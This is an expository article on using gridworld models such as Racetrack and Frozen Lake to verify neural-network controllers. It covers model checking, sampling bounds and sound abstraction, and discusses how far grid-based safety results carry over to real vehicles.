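# Grid Models as Safety Evidence for Physical Control

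## Grid tasks and what it means to verify a controller on one

A grid task, or gridworld, is a control problem in which positions, and often speeds and time, take only a finite number of values. Two well-known examples are Racetrack, in which a car must cross a map of squares from start to finish without hitting a wall, and Frozen Lake, in which a walker must cross slippery ice with holes in it. Researchers often use grid tasks to demonstrate methods for verifying controllers, because a computer can examine every situation in a small grid task. Verifying a controller means proving that it never causes an accident or calculating how likely one is. The controller is usually a neural network that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

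Interest in these methods comes largely from machines that move through the physical world. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists autonomous driving among the areas where learned controllers still lack rigorous guarantees. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Racetrack as "an autonomous driving challenge". Such descriptions can lead readers to treat a proof that a controller is safe on the grid as a reason to trust the verification method, and perhaps even the controller, in a car or an aircraft. The strength of that inference depends on how the grid relates to the machine.

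### A small driving example

Suppose a car approaches a wall along a single lane. The grid has seven distances to the wall, from 0 to 6 cells, and three speeds (0, 1 or 2 cells per time step). A state is a distance and a speed, so there are 21 states. In each state the controller chooses one of three actions, which are to brake (one speed level down), hold, or accelerate (one level up). The road is slippery, so braking or accelerating has no effect one time in ten. The car then moves forward by its speed. The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states under each action form a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A safety property is a condition that must hold throughout every run, in this case that the distance never reaches 0.

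A car starts six cells from a wall at speed 2, and its policy is to hold that speed until the wall is at most three cells away, then brake. Each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1. The car moves from six cells away to four, then two, where it first tries to brake. If that attempt fails, the car hits the wall. If it succeeds, the car moves to one cell away at speed 1 and hits the wall only if its next attempt fails. The probability of a collision is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A policy that starts braking at four cells gives the car more attempts, and the same calculation gives a collision probability of 0.0199, or about 2%.

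Model checking automates this bookkeeping. Katoen's lecture *Introduction* (2007) defines it as an automated technique that systematically checks whether a formal property holds in a finite model. For an MDP, the result is often a probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how this works in *Storm*, a widely used model checker. The user supplies the MDP, a policy and a property. The policy removes all choice from the MDP, leaving only chance, and Storm computes the probability that the property holds. This probability can be compared with any threshold, so the same result shows that the policy that brakes at four cells satisfies "collision probability at most 0.05" and violates "at most 0.01".

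A model checker can also quantify over all policies. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use a robot on a three-by-two grid, where in one state a move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. They ask, for example, for the highest probability any policy can achieve of reaching the goal without entering a hazard. Comparing a learned policy with that figure separates the risk that the task makes unavoidable from the risk that the policy adds. For models too large to enumerate, statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs.

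### Single decisions and whole runs

The verification described so far is closed-loop, meaning it covers the controller together with the motion it causes over time. Much neural network verification is open-loop and checks only single outputs. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier checks that the network does not select "forward" for any sensor reading within some margin of the nominal one. This check needs no model of how the robot moves.

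In the driving example, the late-braking policy passes the open-loop check "brake whenever the wall is three cells away or nearer" in every state, but it still crashes in 19% of runs because the fault lies in what it does one step earlier. A better open-loop property would catch the fault, but finding that property requires knowing how the car moves, which open-loop verification leaves out.

Open-loop tools are nevertheless the mature part of the field. Exact solvers search for an input that produces a forbidden output and return it as a counterexample. Bound-propagation tools compute an outer limit on the network's outputs for a region of inputs, and split the region when the limit is too loose to show whether the region is safe. Other methods map the full set of inputs that lead to unsafe actions, which is slow to do exactly. In the survey's comparison on one aircraft collision-avoidance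 network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds to map that set, while a probabilistic one covered about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

Marzari and colleagues' overview table lists more than a dozen step-wise methods, their term for open-loop ones, and three multi-step methods. They found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, and their own runtime comparison covers only open-loop robustness to sensor noise. They also discuss shielding, in which an extra component blocks any action from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. They note that researchers have so far demonstrated it mainly in small discrete domains. So where learned controllers have closed-loop guarantees, those guarantees often rest on a grid model, and they apply to a machine only to the extent that the grid represents that machine accurately.

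### What a grid removes

If each cell in the example is 5 metres long and each step lasts one second, cell four covers distances from 15 to 20 metres and speed level 2 covers speeds from 7.5 up to 12.5 metres per second. A car 15.5 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second is therefore in the same state as a car 19.5 metres away at 8 metres per second. If both hold their speed for one step, the grid moves both to cell two. But the first car would actually be 3.5 metres from the wall, in cell one, where a collision at that speed is certain in the model. The second would be 11.5 metres away, in cell three.

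A grid model also omits motion between time steps. A vehicle on a two-dimensional grid can be clear of an obstacle at two consecutive steps but have driven through its corner in between. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, define safety by the states at the time steps, but in their simulations they counted a run as safe only if the straight line between consecutive positions also missed the obstacles. Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, derive a general remedy for a drone's limits on height, speed and tilt. They bound how far these quantities can drift within a step and shrink the permitted range by that amount. They left this margin out of their experiments because they judged that the speed and tilt limits were not critical to safety.

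A grid policy also usually receives the exact state, whereas a real car estimates its distance to the wall from a camera or radar. If the sensor reads one cell too far, the policy that should brake at four cells brakes at two, and the collision probability rises from 0.02 to 0.19 with no change to the policy. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models such errors but requires considerably more computation.

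Errors also come from what the modeller left out or guessed. The example has no other traffic and no slope, and its brakes never wear. Its failure rate of one in ten is an assumption. With a rate of three in ten, the early-braking policy collides with probability 0.17, and a model checker computes that number as precisely as the earlier one. Finer cells reduce the rounding errors but do not correct a wrong failure rate.

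### Three relations between a grid and a physical system

A grid can be a stand-in for a physical problem, a numerical approximation of it, or a sound abstraction of it. Each is a finite table of states and transitions, so the three may look identical, but they justify very different conclusions.

A stand-in resembles the physical problem but has no proved relation to it. The car-and-wall example was a stand-in until its distances and times were given in metres and seconds. No result on a stand-in, good or bad, supports a formal conclusion about a real car, but a bad result can support an informal one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a DeepMind suite that tests how learning agents behave and is not a verification benchmark. It calls its grids "minimal safety checks" and argues that an algorithm that misbehaves in so simple a setting is unlikely to behave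 safely in a complicated one. That seems right for failures of the learning algorithm, but the argument is weaker for failures that the grid itself produces. In the example, a car one cell from the wall at speed 2 is certain to hit it only because the grid allows one level of braking per second, and a real car might brake harder. Success on a stand-in is even weaker evidence, because the grid may have removed everything that makes the physical problem hard.

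In a numerical approximation, the grid comes from equations for the continuous motion. The modeller divides the continuous space into cells, picks one representative point in each, and treats every state in the cell as if it were that point. The policy then has one probability of staying safe on the grid and another on the continuous system, and the useful question is how far apart they can be. Schmid, Miller and colleagues prove a bound. If the policy is safe with probability α on the grid, then on a regular grid its safety on the continuous system is at least roughly

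α − N · h · V · Δ

where N is the number of time steps, h measures how sharply the transition probabilities change as the starting point moves, V is the volume of the safe region and Δ is the diameter of a cell. Halving the cells halves the possible loss. It also multiplies the number of cells by two for every dimension of the state, so by four in the plane and by 4,096 in twelve dimensions.

Such a bound can be correct but useless at a practical resolution. The simulated vehicle in the same paper moves for 15 steps in a square of side 10, on cells of side 0.2. At the paper's noise level, the product N · h · V · Δ comes to several thousand, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 0.1 would take cells tens of thousands of times narrower. The policies may well be as safe as they look, but the evidence for that is the 1,000 simulated runs per policy, not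 the theorem. *FAUST²* (2014) describes software that lets the user set a limit on the total error bound. It starts with a coarse grid and refines it where the local error is largest until the bound falls below that limit. Tighter limits take longer to compute.

Schmid, Choi and colleagues compared the success probability calculated on a grid with the success rate of a simulated drone that had to reach a target past obstacles. They designed the grid calculation to be pessimistic, so that its value would be a guaranteed minimum. In a zigzag course it predicted a success rate of 0.003 and the drone achieved 0.44. In the simplest course it predicted 0.995 and the drone achieved 0.91, which is below the guaranteed minimum. They attribute this to small samples, since they estimated the transition probabilities from 200 simulated flights per command and tested each policy on 100. The test flights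 cannot explain much of the gap, because a true success rate of 0.995 would almost never produce nine failures in a hundred. The likelier source is error in the estimated transition probabilities, which the theorem assumes are exact.

A sound abstraction includes every behaviour of the continuous system. If the real car might end up in any of several cells, the model must contain a transition to each. For a car in cell four holding speed level 2, the remaining distance after one second is between 2.5 and 12.5 metres, so the model needs transitions to cells one, two and three. The original example was unsound because it had only the transition to cell two. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) explains that when the finite model matches every transition of the concrete system, a safety controller for the model yields one for the concrete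 system. The controller looks up the cell that contains the current state and applies an action that is safe for that cell. With the kind of abstraction in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), the controller needs only one extra component, a quantizer, which reports the current cell.

A sound abstraction can produce false alarms. In the sound version of the example, a car that holds its speed can go from cell six to cell three in one step and from cell three into the wall in the next. No real car can do this, because it starts at least 25 metres from the wall and covers less than 25 metres in two seconds. The model includes this run because it does not track where the car is within a cell. A "safe" verdict on a sound abstraction carries over to the continuous system, but an "unsafe" verdict is inconclusive until someone finds a concrete counterexample,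 meaning a real start state and a run from it that ends in a collision. If the cells are very large, a sound model may give an "unsafe" verdict for every controller.

Even here, "the continuous system" means a set of equations. If a car's brakes are weaker than the equations allow, the abstraction no longer includes everything the car can do, so the proof does not cover it.

### Whether the method works and whether the car is safe

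A result on a grid can support the claim that a verification method returns correct answers about the models it receives, quickly enough to be useful. Grids provide good evidence for this because they are small enough for an exact model checker to compute the true probability, which researchers can then compare with the answer from a faster or more general method. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the grid resembles a road.

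Scale is harder to handle, because two state variables with ten values each give 100 combinations, while twelve give a trillion. Schmid, Choi and colleagues handled a drone with twelve state variables by forcing it to come to rest every 2.5 seconds. This left only two position coordinates to put on the grid, but reduced the drone's performance somewhat. Mazouni and colleagues point out that several of the methods they review need a formal model of the task. A grid task is already such a model, but for a car in traffic somebody has to write one and justify it.

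Showing that a particular physical system is safe requires a different kind of evidence. Katoen tells students that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system", so testing the real system remains essential. Edward Lee's 2015 essay *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that any definite statement about a system's safety is a statement about a model, and that it applies to the physical system only if the model is faithful. Lee still sees value in simple models. A detailed model of a collision, for example, has so many uncertain parameters that a simple one may predict just as well. Engineers can also build the physical system to imitate the model, as chip makers do with digital logic. The drone that stops every 2.5 seconds is a modest example, since its designers changed its behaviour to suit a model they could analyse.

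*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes the use of probabilistic model checking in mobile robots in offices and care homes, and in a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. These deployments show that the technique is practical outside the laboratory. They would be evidence that its safety figures are right only if someone compared the models' predicted failure rates with the robots' actual ones.

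## Racetrack: driving reduced to a grid

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game, which Martin Gardner described in *Scientific American* in 1973. Players draw a track on squared paper and try to reach the goal line quickly without running into the edge. In 1995 Barto, Bradtke and Singh used a one-player version with an element of chance to test learning algorithms, and it later became a common benchmark in AI planning. Two of the usual maps, Barto-small and Barto-big, are named after Barto.

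Around 2020, researchers at Saarland University, TU Dresden and several partner institutes adopted Racetrack as a shared test case for verifying neural controllers. Much of their work belongs to CPEC, a German research centre that studies how to make automated decisions understandable. They chose the game as a stand-in for driving because it resembles driving, although its rules do not come from a car's equations of motion.

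### The rules

Four whole numbers describe the car: its position (x, y) on the map and its velocity (dx, dy) in cells per time step. At each step the controller can change each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives it nine possible accelerations. The model adds the chosen acceleration to the velocity, then adds the new velocity to the position. For example, a car at (3,5) with velocity (2,0) and acceleration (1,1) reaches velocity (3,1) and moves to (6,6).

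The acceleration fails with a probability that the modeller sets. When it fails, the car keeps its previous velocity. CPEC's *Racetrack Variants* explains that this represents a slippery road. In the example, a failure takes the car to (5,5), with its velocity still (2,0).

The game does reproduce one real difficulty of driving, which is that stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. A car moving at speed v in one direction needs v successful braking steps to stop, and it covers v(v − 1)/2 more cells during those steps: 1 cell at speed 2, 6 at speed 4 and 28 at speed 8. A controller therefore has to slow down well before a bend, and each failed attempt to brake keeps the car at its old speed for another step.

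Because a fast car jumps several cells at a time, the model must also check the cells in between. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line between the old and new positions and rounds each point to the nearest cell. The number of points is the larger of the two velocity components. A move from (3,5) to (6,6) has three points, (4, 5.33), (5, 5.67) and (6,6), which round to (4,5), (5,6) and (6,6). The car crashes if it leaves the map or if any of these cells is a wall.

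This rule corrects an earlier one that always used the horizontal velocity as the number of points to check. For a move of one cell sideways and four cells up, the earlier rule checked only the destination, so the car could pass through a wall on the way. The corrected rule still has small gaps. Halfway through a move of (2,1), the car crosses from one cell into the next, but the rule checks only one of them, so the car could clip a corner.

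### Estimating crash probabilities from simulated runs

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) asked how much risk a trained network creates on Racetrack and how it compares with the best possible policy. The network receives the current state and returns an acceleration, which settles every choice in the MDP and leaves only chance. A program then simulates many runs from one start cell and counts the crashes. It calls the network without analysing its weights, and it doesn't need to store the full set of states.

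The number of runs depends on the accuracy required. Let q be the true crash probability from one start cell, and let q′ be the fraction of n independent runs that crash. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|q′ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The Racetrack experiments used an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, so the right-hand side may be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

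n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.6889 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445 runs.

The number of states does not appear in this formula, so a larger map needs no more runs per start cell. But reducing the error to 0.0001 would take 184 million runs, so the method suits crash probabilities of a few per cent much better than the very small ones that matter in aviation or road traffic.

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, so a sampling program can often stop sooner. By the usual normal approximation, a start cell with a crash probability of 0.5 needs about 9,600 runs, while one with a probability of 0.05 needs about 1,800. This is why the group's analysis took longest for networks in the middle of their training. Barely trained networks almost always crashed and well-trained ones rarely did, so both were quick to analyse.

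The 95% confidence also applies to each start cell separately. Barto-small has 233 possible start cells, so up to a dozen estimates on its map could be wrong by more than 0.01. Dividing the permitted error probability of 0.05 by 233 gives 95% confidence in the whole map at once, but raises the requirement to about 45,700 runs per cell.

### What the maps revealed

The networks in these experiments had 15 inputs: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. They had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output for each acceleration. Training gave 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 20 to 50 points for a crash. The networks learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalty was heavier, and to crash quickly when it was lighter. The researchers therefore chose the penalty to make learning work,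 and a high training score did not necessarily mean a low crash probability.

The group coloured each start cell by the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, with one acceleration in five failing. On Barto-small (12 by 35 cells), the best network had a crash probability below 0.1 from most cells. On Barto-big (30 by 33) and a circular track named Ring (45 by 50), the probability exceeded 0.5 over large parts of the map. A simple hand-written controller that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal did only moderately worse than the best networks.

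The maps also showed faults that were not visible in the training scores. On Barto-big, the score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, yet in one area near the start the chance of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. On Ring, a network whose training runs all began at the start line found the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper half of the track. Starting the runs from random cells fixed this. These results are good evidence that the method works as a diagnostic tool.

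*Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) tests one network on the road it trained on and on a much more slippery one, where the failure probability was 0.5 instead of 0.2. On Barto-big, a model checker also computed the best result any policy could achieve on the slippery road. Even the best policy could not always reach the goal, but the network matched it only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere.

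This test is a small version of the sim-to-real gap, with a second grid in place of the real world. The network had learned to drive with one failure rate and performed poorly with another. On a real road, nobody would know the new rate in advance, so they couldn't compute the best possible result for comparison.

In later experiments the group enlarged Barto-big by replacing every cell with a block of up to five by five cells. The largest version had almost 150 million states. The time per start cell rose in proportion to the size of the map, while the number of runs hardly rose, as the formula predicts. The whole study took more than 158,000 hours of processing because the number of start cells also grew.

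Smaller cells did not bring the model closer to continuous motion here, because the car could still change its speed by only one of these smaller cells per step. In effect, the same car drove on a track up to five times as long. A finer approximation of the original track would also have given the car a proportionally larger choice of accelerations.

### Proofs that cover every run

Simulated runs can miss a rare crash, but for a small model, a computer can calculate the failure probability exactly, as the section on Frozen Lake shows. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) instead tried to prove that no run of up to 50 steps ends in a crash. They analysed a version of Racetrack in which a C program of about 400 lines moves the car and calls a neural network to choose each acceleration.

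Their technique, abstract interpretation, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, keeping each set large enough to include everything that could occur. On Racetrack, the program analysis first computes a set of states that the car might be in. A second tool takes this set and returns every acceleration that the network might select in any of those states. The program analysis then applies these accelerations to get a new set of states, and the cycle repeats. If no set includes a collision, the start cell is safe.

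Both halves of the analysis were necessary. When Christakis and colleagues left out the network analysis and assumed the network might return any acceleration, they could not prove a single start cell safe on any of the three maps.

Christakis and colleagues treated failed accelerations differently from the sampling experiments. Their analysis has no probabilities, so it must allow for every possible pattern of failures, including one in which every attempt to brake or turn fails. A moving car could then do nothing to avoid the next wall, so its safety could not be proved. They therefore switched the failures off near obstacles. In their easiest setting, every acceleration works whenever the car is within three cells of a wall. The table gives the results for well-trained networks in this setting.

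| Map | Possible start cells | Proved to reach the goal without a crash | Average time per start cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | 233 | 216 | 14 min 53 s |
| Barto-big | 549 | 455 | 18 min 55 s |
| Ring | about 700 | 499 | 11 min 33 s |

A 48-core computer processed many start cells in parallel and finished each map in one to four hours. The number of proofs fell when failures could occur closer to the walls. Some of the start cells without proofs may be false alarms.

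Barto-big therefore looks mostly safe in this study and dangerous in the sampling study. The results are compatible because the studies trained their networks separately, and only the sampling study let the brakes fail beside a wall, where failures do the most harm. Although the map and driving rules are the same in both studies, a claim that a network is "safe on Barto-big" means little unless it specifies the noise rule.

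Christakis and colleagues also tested a safeguard similar to a shield. Before each move, the program simulated up to three further moves, and if it found a crash, it reversed the acceleration that the network had selected. This made the car safer, and with a moderately trained network on Barto-small, some additional start cells became provable. But it also made the program harder to analyse. The average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes, and a few cells that were provable with one move of lookahead were no longer provable with three.

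On Barto-big, the researchers proved crash avoidance alone from more start cells for a poorly trained network than for a moderately trained one. They suspect the poorly trained network had learned to avoid crashes before it learned to reach the goal. Their main results therefore also require the car to reach the goal.

### Grouping states with predicates

The analysis by Christakis and colleagues examined one start cell at a time. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021) presents a method that handles many start states at once. The method groups together all states that satisfy exactly the same conditions, or predicates, from a list. The resulting abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if the policy can lead from at least one state in A to a state in B.

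Suppose the only predicates are "x is at most 4" and "dx is at most 1". A car at (3,5) with velocity (2,0) satisfies the first but not the second. If the network selects the acceleration (1,1), the car moves to x = 6 and enters a different group. A car at x = 0 with the same velocity and acceleration moves only to x = 3 and stays in its group. The abstract model must contain both transitions.

The result is a sound abstraction of the grid task, so the policy is safe on the grid if no path leads from a start group to a group containing an unsafe state. The proof does not extend beyond the grid, which is only a stand-in for driving.

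Most of the work is finding the transitions. For each pair of groups and each action, a solver must check whether the first group contains a state in which the network selects that action and the car lands in the second group. With m predicates, there can be up to 2^m groups. Vinzent and Hoffmann saved time by first allowing positions and speeds to be fractions, which suits Marabou, a specialised solver for neural networks. If the solver finds no solution with fractions allowed, the transition is impossible. Only the remaining cases need a slower search for whole-number solutions.

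Their experiment simplified Racetrack further by setting the probability of failure to zero and checking for walls only where the car landed, so the car could jump over them. The networks received only the position and velocity and had two hidden layers of 16, 24, 32 or 64 neurons each. Each analysis of Barto-small could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

In tests with up to about a thousand start states, the number of groups that the car could reach rose only slightly after the first hundred. This suggests that the method can handle large sets of start states. The choice of solver mattered a great deal, and in some settings the variant that relied on the general-purpose solver Z3 finished none of its tasks. Vinzent and Hoffmann studied only speed and size and did not report whether any of the networks was safe. The experiment therefore supports the feasibility of the method but gives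 no safety result, even for the grid.

Later versions removed some of these limits. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, report that the method can outperform both listing every state and checking runs up to a fixed length. According to Mazouni and colleagues, the test problems in that work included actions with several possible outcomes, but the user still had to supply the predicates.

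Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this step with counterexample-guided refinement. The tool starts with a few predicates and looks for a path to an unsafe group. If no real run follows that path, it adds predicates that rule the path out and tries again. In their experiments, only this approach proved policies safe. The competing approach translated the whole problem for nuXmv, an established model checker.

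### The case for laboratory conditions

To explain why a group interested in autonomous driving would spend years on such a simple game, Baier and colleagues divide automated driving into three stages. A vehicle must first perceive its surroundings, then predict what others will do and how risky the situation is, and finally decide how to drive. An MDP could in principle describe all the information needed for the last stage, but it would be far too large to write down. Racetrack keeps only that stage and uses a small MDP with perfect information.

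They concede that the result is "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving", but argue that Racetrack gives different verification methods a common basis for comparison, can be made any size, and has public models and tools. Researchers can also add realistic features one at a time. They describe these advantages as laboratory conditions.

The description fits experiments on verification methods well. In the Ring experiment, for example, the researchers could start the car anywhere and repeat each run thousands of times, which let them discover that the network had ignored half the track. The description fits less well if the aim is to learn about cars. Physicists can apply a laboratory result outside the laboratory when they have a theory of the influences they excluded, such as friction, but Racetrack has no theory relating a crash probability on the grid to one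 on a road.

The group addresses this difficulty with a road map that starts with Racetrack and removes seven simplifications. If the verification methods still work after each step, confidence in using them for real vehicles should grow. The table lists these simplifications and extensions described by Baier and colleagues, by CPEC, and by Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025) in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*.

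| Item on the 2020 road map | Extensions | Analysis of the extended task |
|---|---|---|
| Resource consumption | Fuel tanks of different sizes, different engines | Suitable for existing model checkers |
| Road and weather conditions | Tarmac, sand, ice, broken road | Suitable for existing model checkers, except in the 2025 version |
| Moving obstacles | Lane changing among slower cars, town traffic | Test generation and visual analysis |
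| Fine discretisation | Up to 25 cells in place of one, with unchanged acceleration | Deep statistical model checking |
| Continuous dynamics | Announced, without published details on the project page | No results on the project page |
| The driver's own perspective | A limited view around the car | Test generation and visual analysis |
| Incomplete information | Distant traffic out of view | Visual analysis |

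The first two items were the easiest. Different engines change the limits on speed and acceleration, and different surfaces change the probability that an acceleration fails. The extended task is still a finite MDP. CPEC publishes these versions in JANI, a modelling language that most current model checkers accept. Baier and colleagues mention a study that used these versions to compare how well different vehicle configurations suited a task.

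The benchmark offers little to assess for continuous dynamics. CPEC's *Racetrack*, an undated project page, lists continuous motion, planes and drones among the benchmark's extensions but gives no verification results for them. A later section covers research on a real racing car, such as *Case Study* (2019), which started with continuous motion.

### Traffic and a limited view

The 2020 paper already described a lane-changing task in which the car sees only a certain area around it and must overtake slower vehicles. To analyse it, the group adapted fuzzing, a technique that automatically varies inputs in search of failures. They looked for traffic situations that are safe in themselves but in which the network goes on to cause an accident. Each one is a genuine counterexample on the grid, but because this is testing, finding none does not guarantee that the network is safe.

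In the 2025 version, a program assembles a new street map for each training run from 16 types of tile, each nine by nine cells. A navigation system sets the route, and the network drives the car. Ice can make the car slide in a random direction, sand can stop it, and broken road can damage its tyres and limit its speed to one cell per step. Other cars keep to the right, always move one cell per step, and turn at random at junctions. The network takes only a fixed-size window of the map as input, so it can train on small maps and then drive on larger ones.

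This is much closer to driving than the original game, but perception remains simple. The model randomizes the car's movement and the other traffic, while the network receives accurate information about everything inside its window. A camera-based controller would complicate deep statistical model checking, because the program would have to turn every grid state into a realistic image before calling the network.

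Gros, Groß and colleagues evaluated a tool that displays the network's runs and highlights situations in which a crash is close. They gave 68 students either the full tool or a plain display of the runs. The students first classified seven given situations, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They then searched for examples themselves, and those with the full tool found about 15% more correct ones and explained them better. The study measured how well people understood the network's driving and did not estimate or bound the network's crash probability. The researchers listed statistical model checking of the new task as future work.

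With other cars on the road, the obstacle is the number of situations to check. Hoeffding's formula still requires 18,445 runs per situation for an error of 0.01, however many cars there are. On Barto-small, a complete map of crash probabilities for a car that starts at rest covers 233 start cells. If five other cars could each occupy any of those cells, every start cell would have almost 700 billion arrangements of traffic. Gros, Groß and colleagues note that methods for filtering these situations do not yet exist for their task.

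The modeller could avoid this by also choosing the traffic at random and estimating an average crash probability for each start cell. That would be computationally feasible, but the result would depend on how the modeller expects other drivers to behave, and a low average could hide a rare arrangement in which the network always crashes. An exhaustive method would need explicit limits on what other cars can do, just as Christakis and colleagues needed a limit on where the brakes could fail. Otherwise, other cars could ram the controlled car, and no policy would be safe. The proof would hold only for traffic that respects those limits.

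## Frozen Lake: an exact failure probability for a small model

Sampling on Racetrack gave crash probabilities to within about 0.01. Frozen Lake is small enough for a computer to calculate the failure probability directly. The standard map has 16 numbered squares. A walker starts in the top left corner and must reach a frisbee in the bottom right without falling into any of the four holes.

| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
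|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

At each step the walker chooses up, down, left or right. According to Gym's *Frozen Lake*, a documentation page for a popular collection of training tasks, the walker moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. A walker who chooses left may therefore go left, up or down, but never right. A move off the edge of the map leaves the walker in place. Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* describes the current version, in which users can change the probability of moving in the chosen direction, but slips are still only perpendicular to it.

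This rule often lets the walker pass a hole without risk. Square 4 has a hole to its right, so the safe action there is "left", which moves the walker up or down or leaves it in place.

### From a trained network to a probability

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects trained policies with the model checker Storm. On Frozen Lake, the tool starts at square 0 and queries the network for an action. It adds the squares this action can lead to, queries the network on each of them, and continues until no new squares appear. The result is a Markov chain, a model without choices. The tool doesn't analyse the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size or design.

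Storm then solves a system of equations with one unknown per square. The probability of falling in is 1 in a hole and 0 at the frisbee. On any other square, it is the average of the probabilities on the squares where the walker may land next, weighted by how likely each landing is. Storm usually solves such equations numerically, so an "exact" answer has a small error that the user controls. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give the default precision as one in a million. When they loosened it to 0.1 for a children's board game, the computed chance of winning changed from 0.63 to 0.58.

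Gross and colleagues trained a network on Frozen Lake for 100,000 runs, and the model checker Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the walker falls into a hole. The walker falls in only from square 6, which lies between two holes. It reaches that square by slipping from square 9 to square 10 and then up to square 6. The policy chooses left there, which leads into a hole one time in three, and no other choice is safer.

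The equations can be solved by hand. A policy that avoids every avoidable risk falls in with probability 3/17, or about 0.176, so the trained network is about as safe as the task allows. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* reports a best possible success probability of 0.822, slightly below the hand-calculated 14/17 (0.824), because its model rounds one third to 0.33.

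The exact figures also show a small mistake in the COOL-MC paper, which describes a walker who gets from square 9 down to square 13 as safe for the rest of the run. This walker can slip back up to square 9, and the probability of falling in from square 13 is 2/17, or 0.12. If that probability were zero, the paper's other figures would give a total risk of 0.12 instead of 0.18.

COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the environment a network trains in and the MDP that Storm checks. For Frozen Lake, both follow the same short list of rules, so anyone can compare them.

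### Where the computer runs out of memory

Frozen Lake requires very little computation. Its MDP has 17 states and 152 transitions. The trained policy reaches only 14 of these states, with 34 transitions, and COOL-MC built the resulting Markov chain in a quarter of a second.

Gross and colleagues looked for the tool's limits on another grid task, in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles. They used a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

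| Grid | States under the policy | Transitions under the policy | Time to build the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 min | Checked in under 4 min |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 min | Checked in just over 5 min |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 min | Check failed |

Fixing the policy first helped considerably, since Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid, which has 119 million transitions. Even with a fixed policy, the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's side length, because the agent and both obstacles each have two coordinates. A larger computer could therefore only handle grids a few cells wider.

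The method requires only a finite model of manageable size, which need not be a grid. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), for example, applies the tool to a model of intensive care.

COOL-MC can also examine simple sensor errors. In one taxi task, the fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At any of these levels, the modified policy may take any action that the original policy would take at one of the three. Storm then computes the best and worst outcomes. This covers confusion among states in a known group, but not a controller that combines many uncertain readings over time.

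### How a proof of safety depends on the slip rule

A smaller lake shows how strongly such a result can depend on the model. Two ice squares, A and B, and a goal lie in a row. There are walls above the row and to the left of A, and a hole below each ice square. Let a and b be the probabilities of eventually falling into a hole from A and from B.

Suppose the walker always chooses right. From either square, the walker moves right, bumps into the wall above or falls into the hole below, with probability 1/3 each:

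a = (1/3)b + (1/3)a + 1/3

b = (1/3) · 0 + (1/3)b + 1/3

The second equation gives b = 1/2, and the first then gives a = 3/4.

Now suppose the walker always pushes up against the wall. Slips go left or right, so the walker never moves down:

a = (2/3)a + (1/3)b

b = (1/3)b + (1/3)a + (1/3) · 0

The only solution is a = b = 0. The walker drifts along the wall and reaches the goal after nine steps on average. A model checker would correctly report that this policy has a failure probability of zero.

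Next, let the agent slip backwards 5% of the time and divide the remaining 95% equally among the other three directions, so that each has a probability of about 0.3167. For a walker pushing up, backwards means into the hole:

a = 0.6333a + 0.3167b + 0.05

b = 0.3167b + 0.3167a + 0.05

The solution is a ≈ 0.33 and b ≈ 0.23, so the failure probability from A rises from the "proved" value of 0 to about one in three. Even a 1% chance of slipping backwards raises it to about 0.08.

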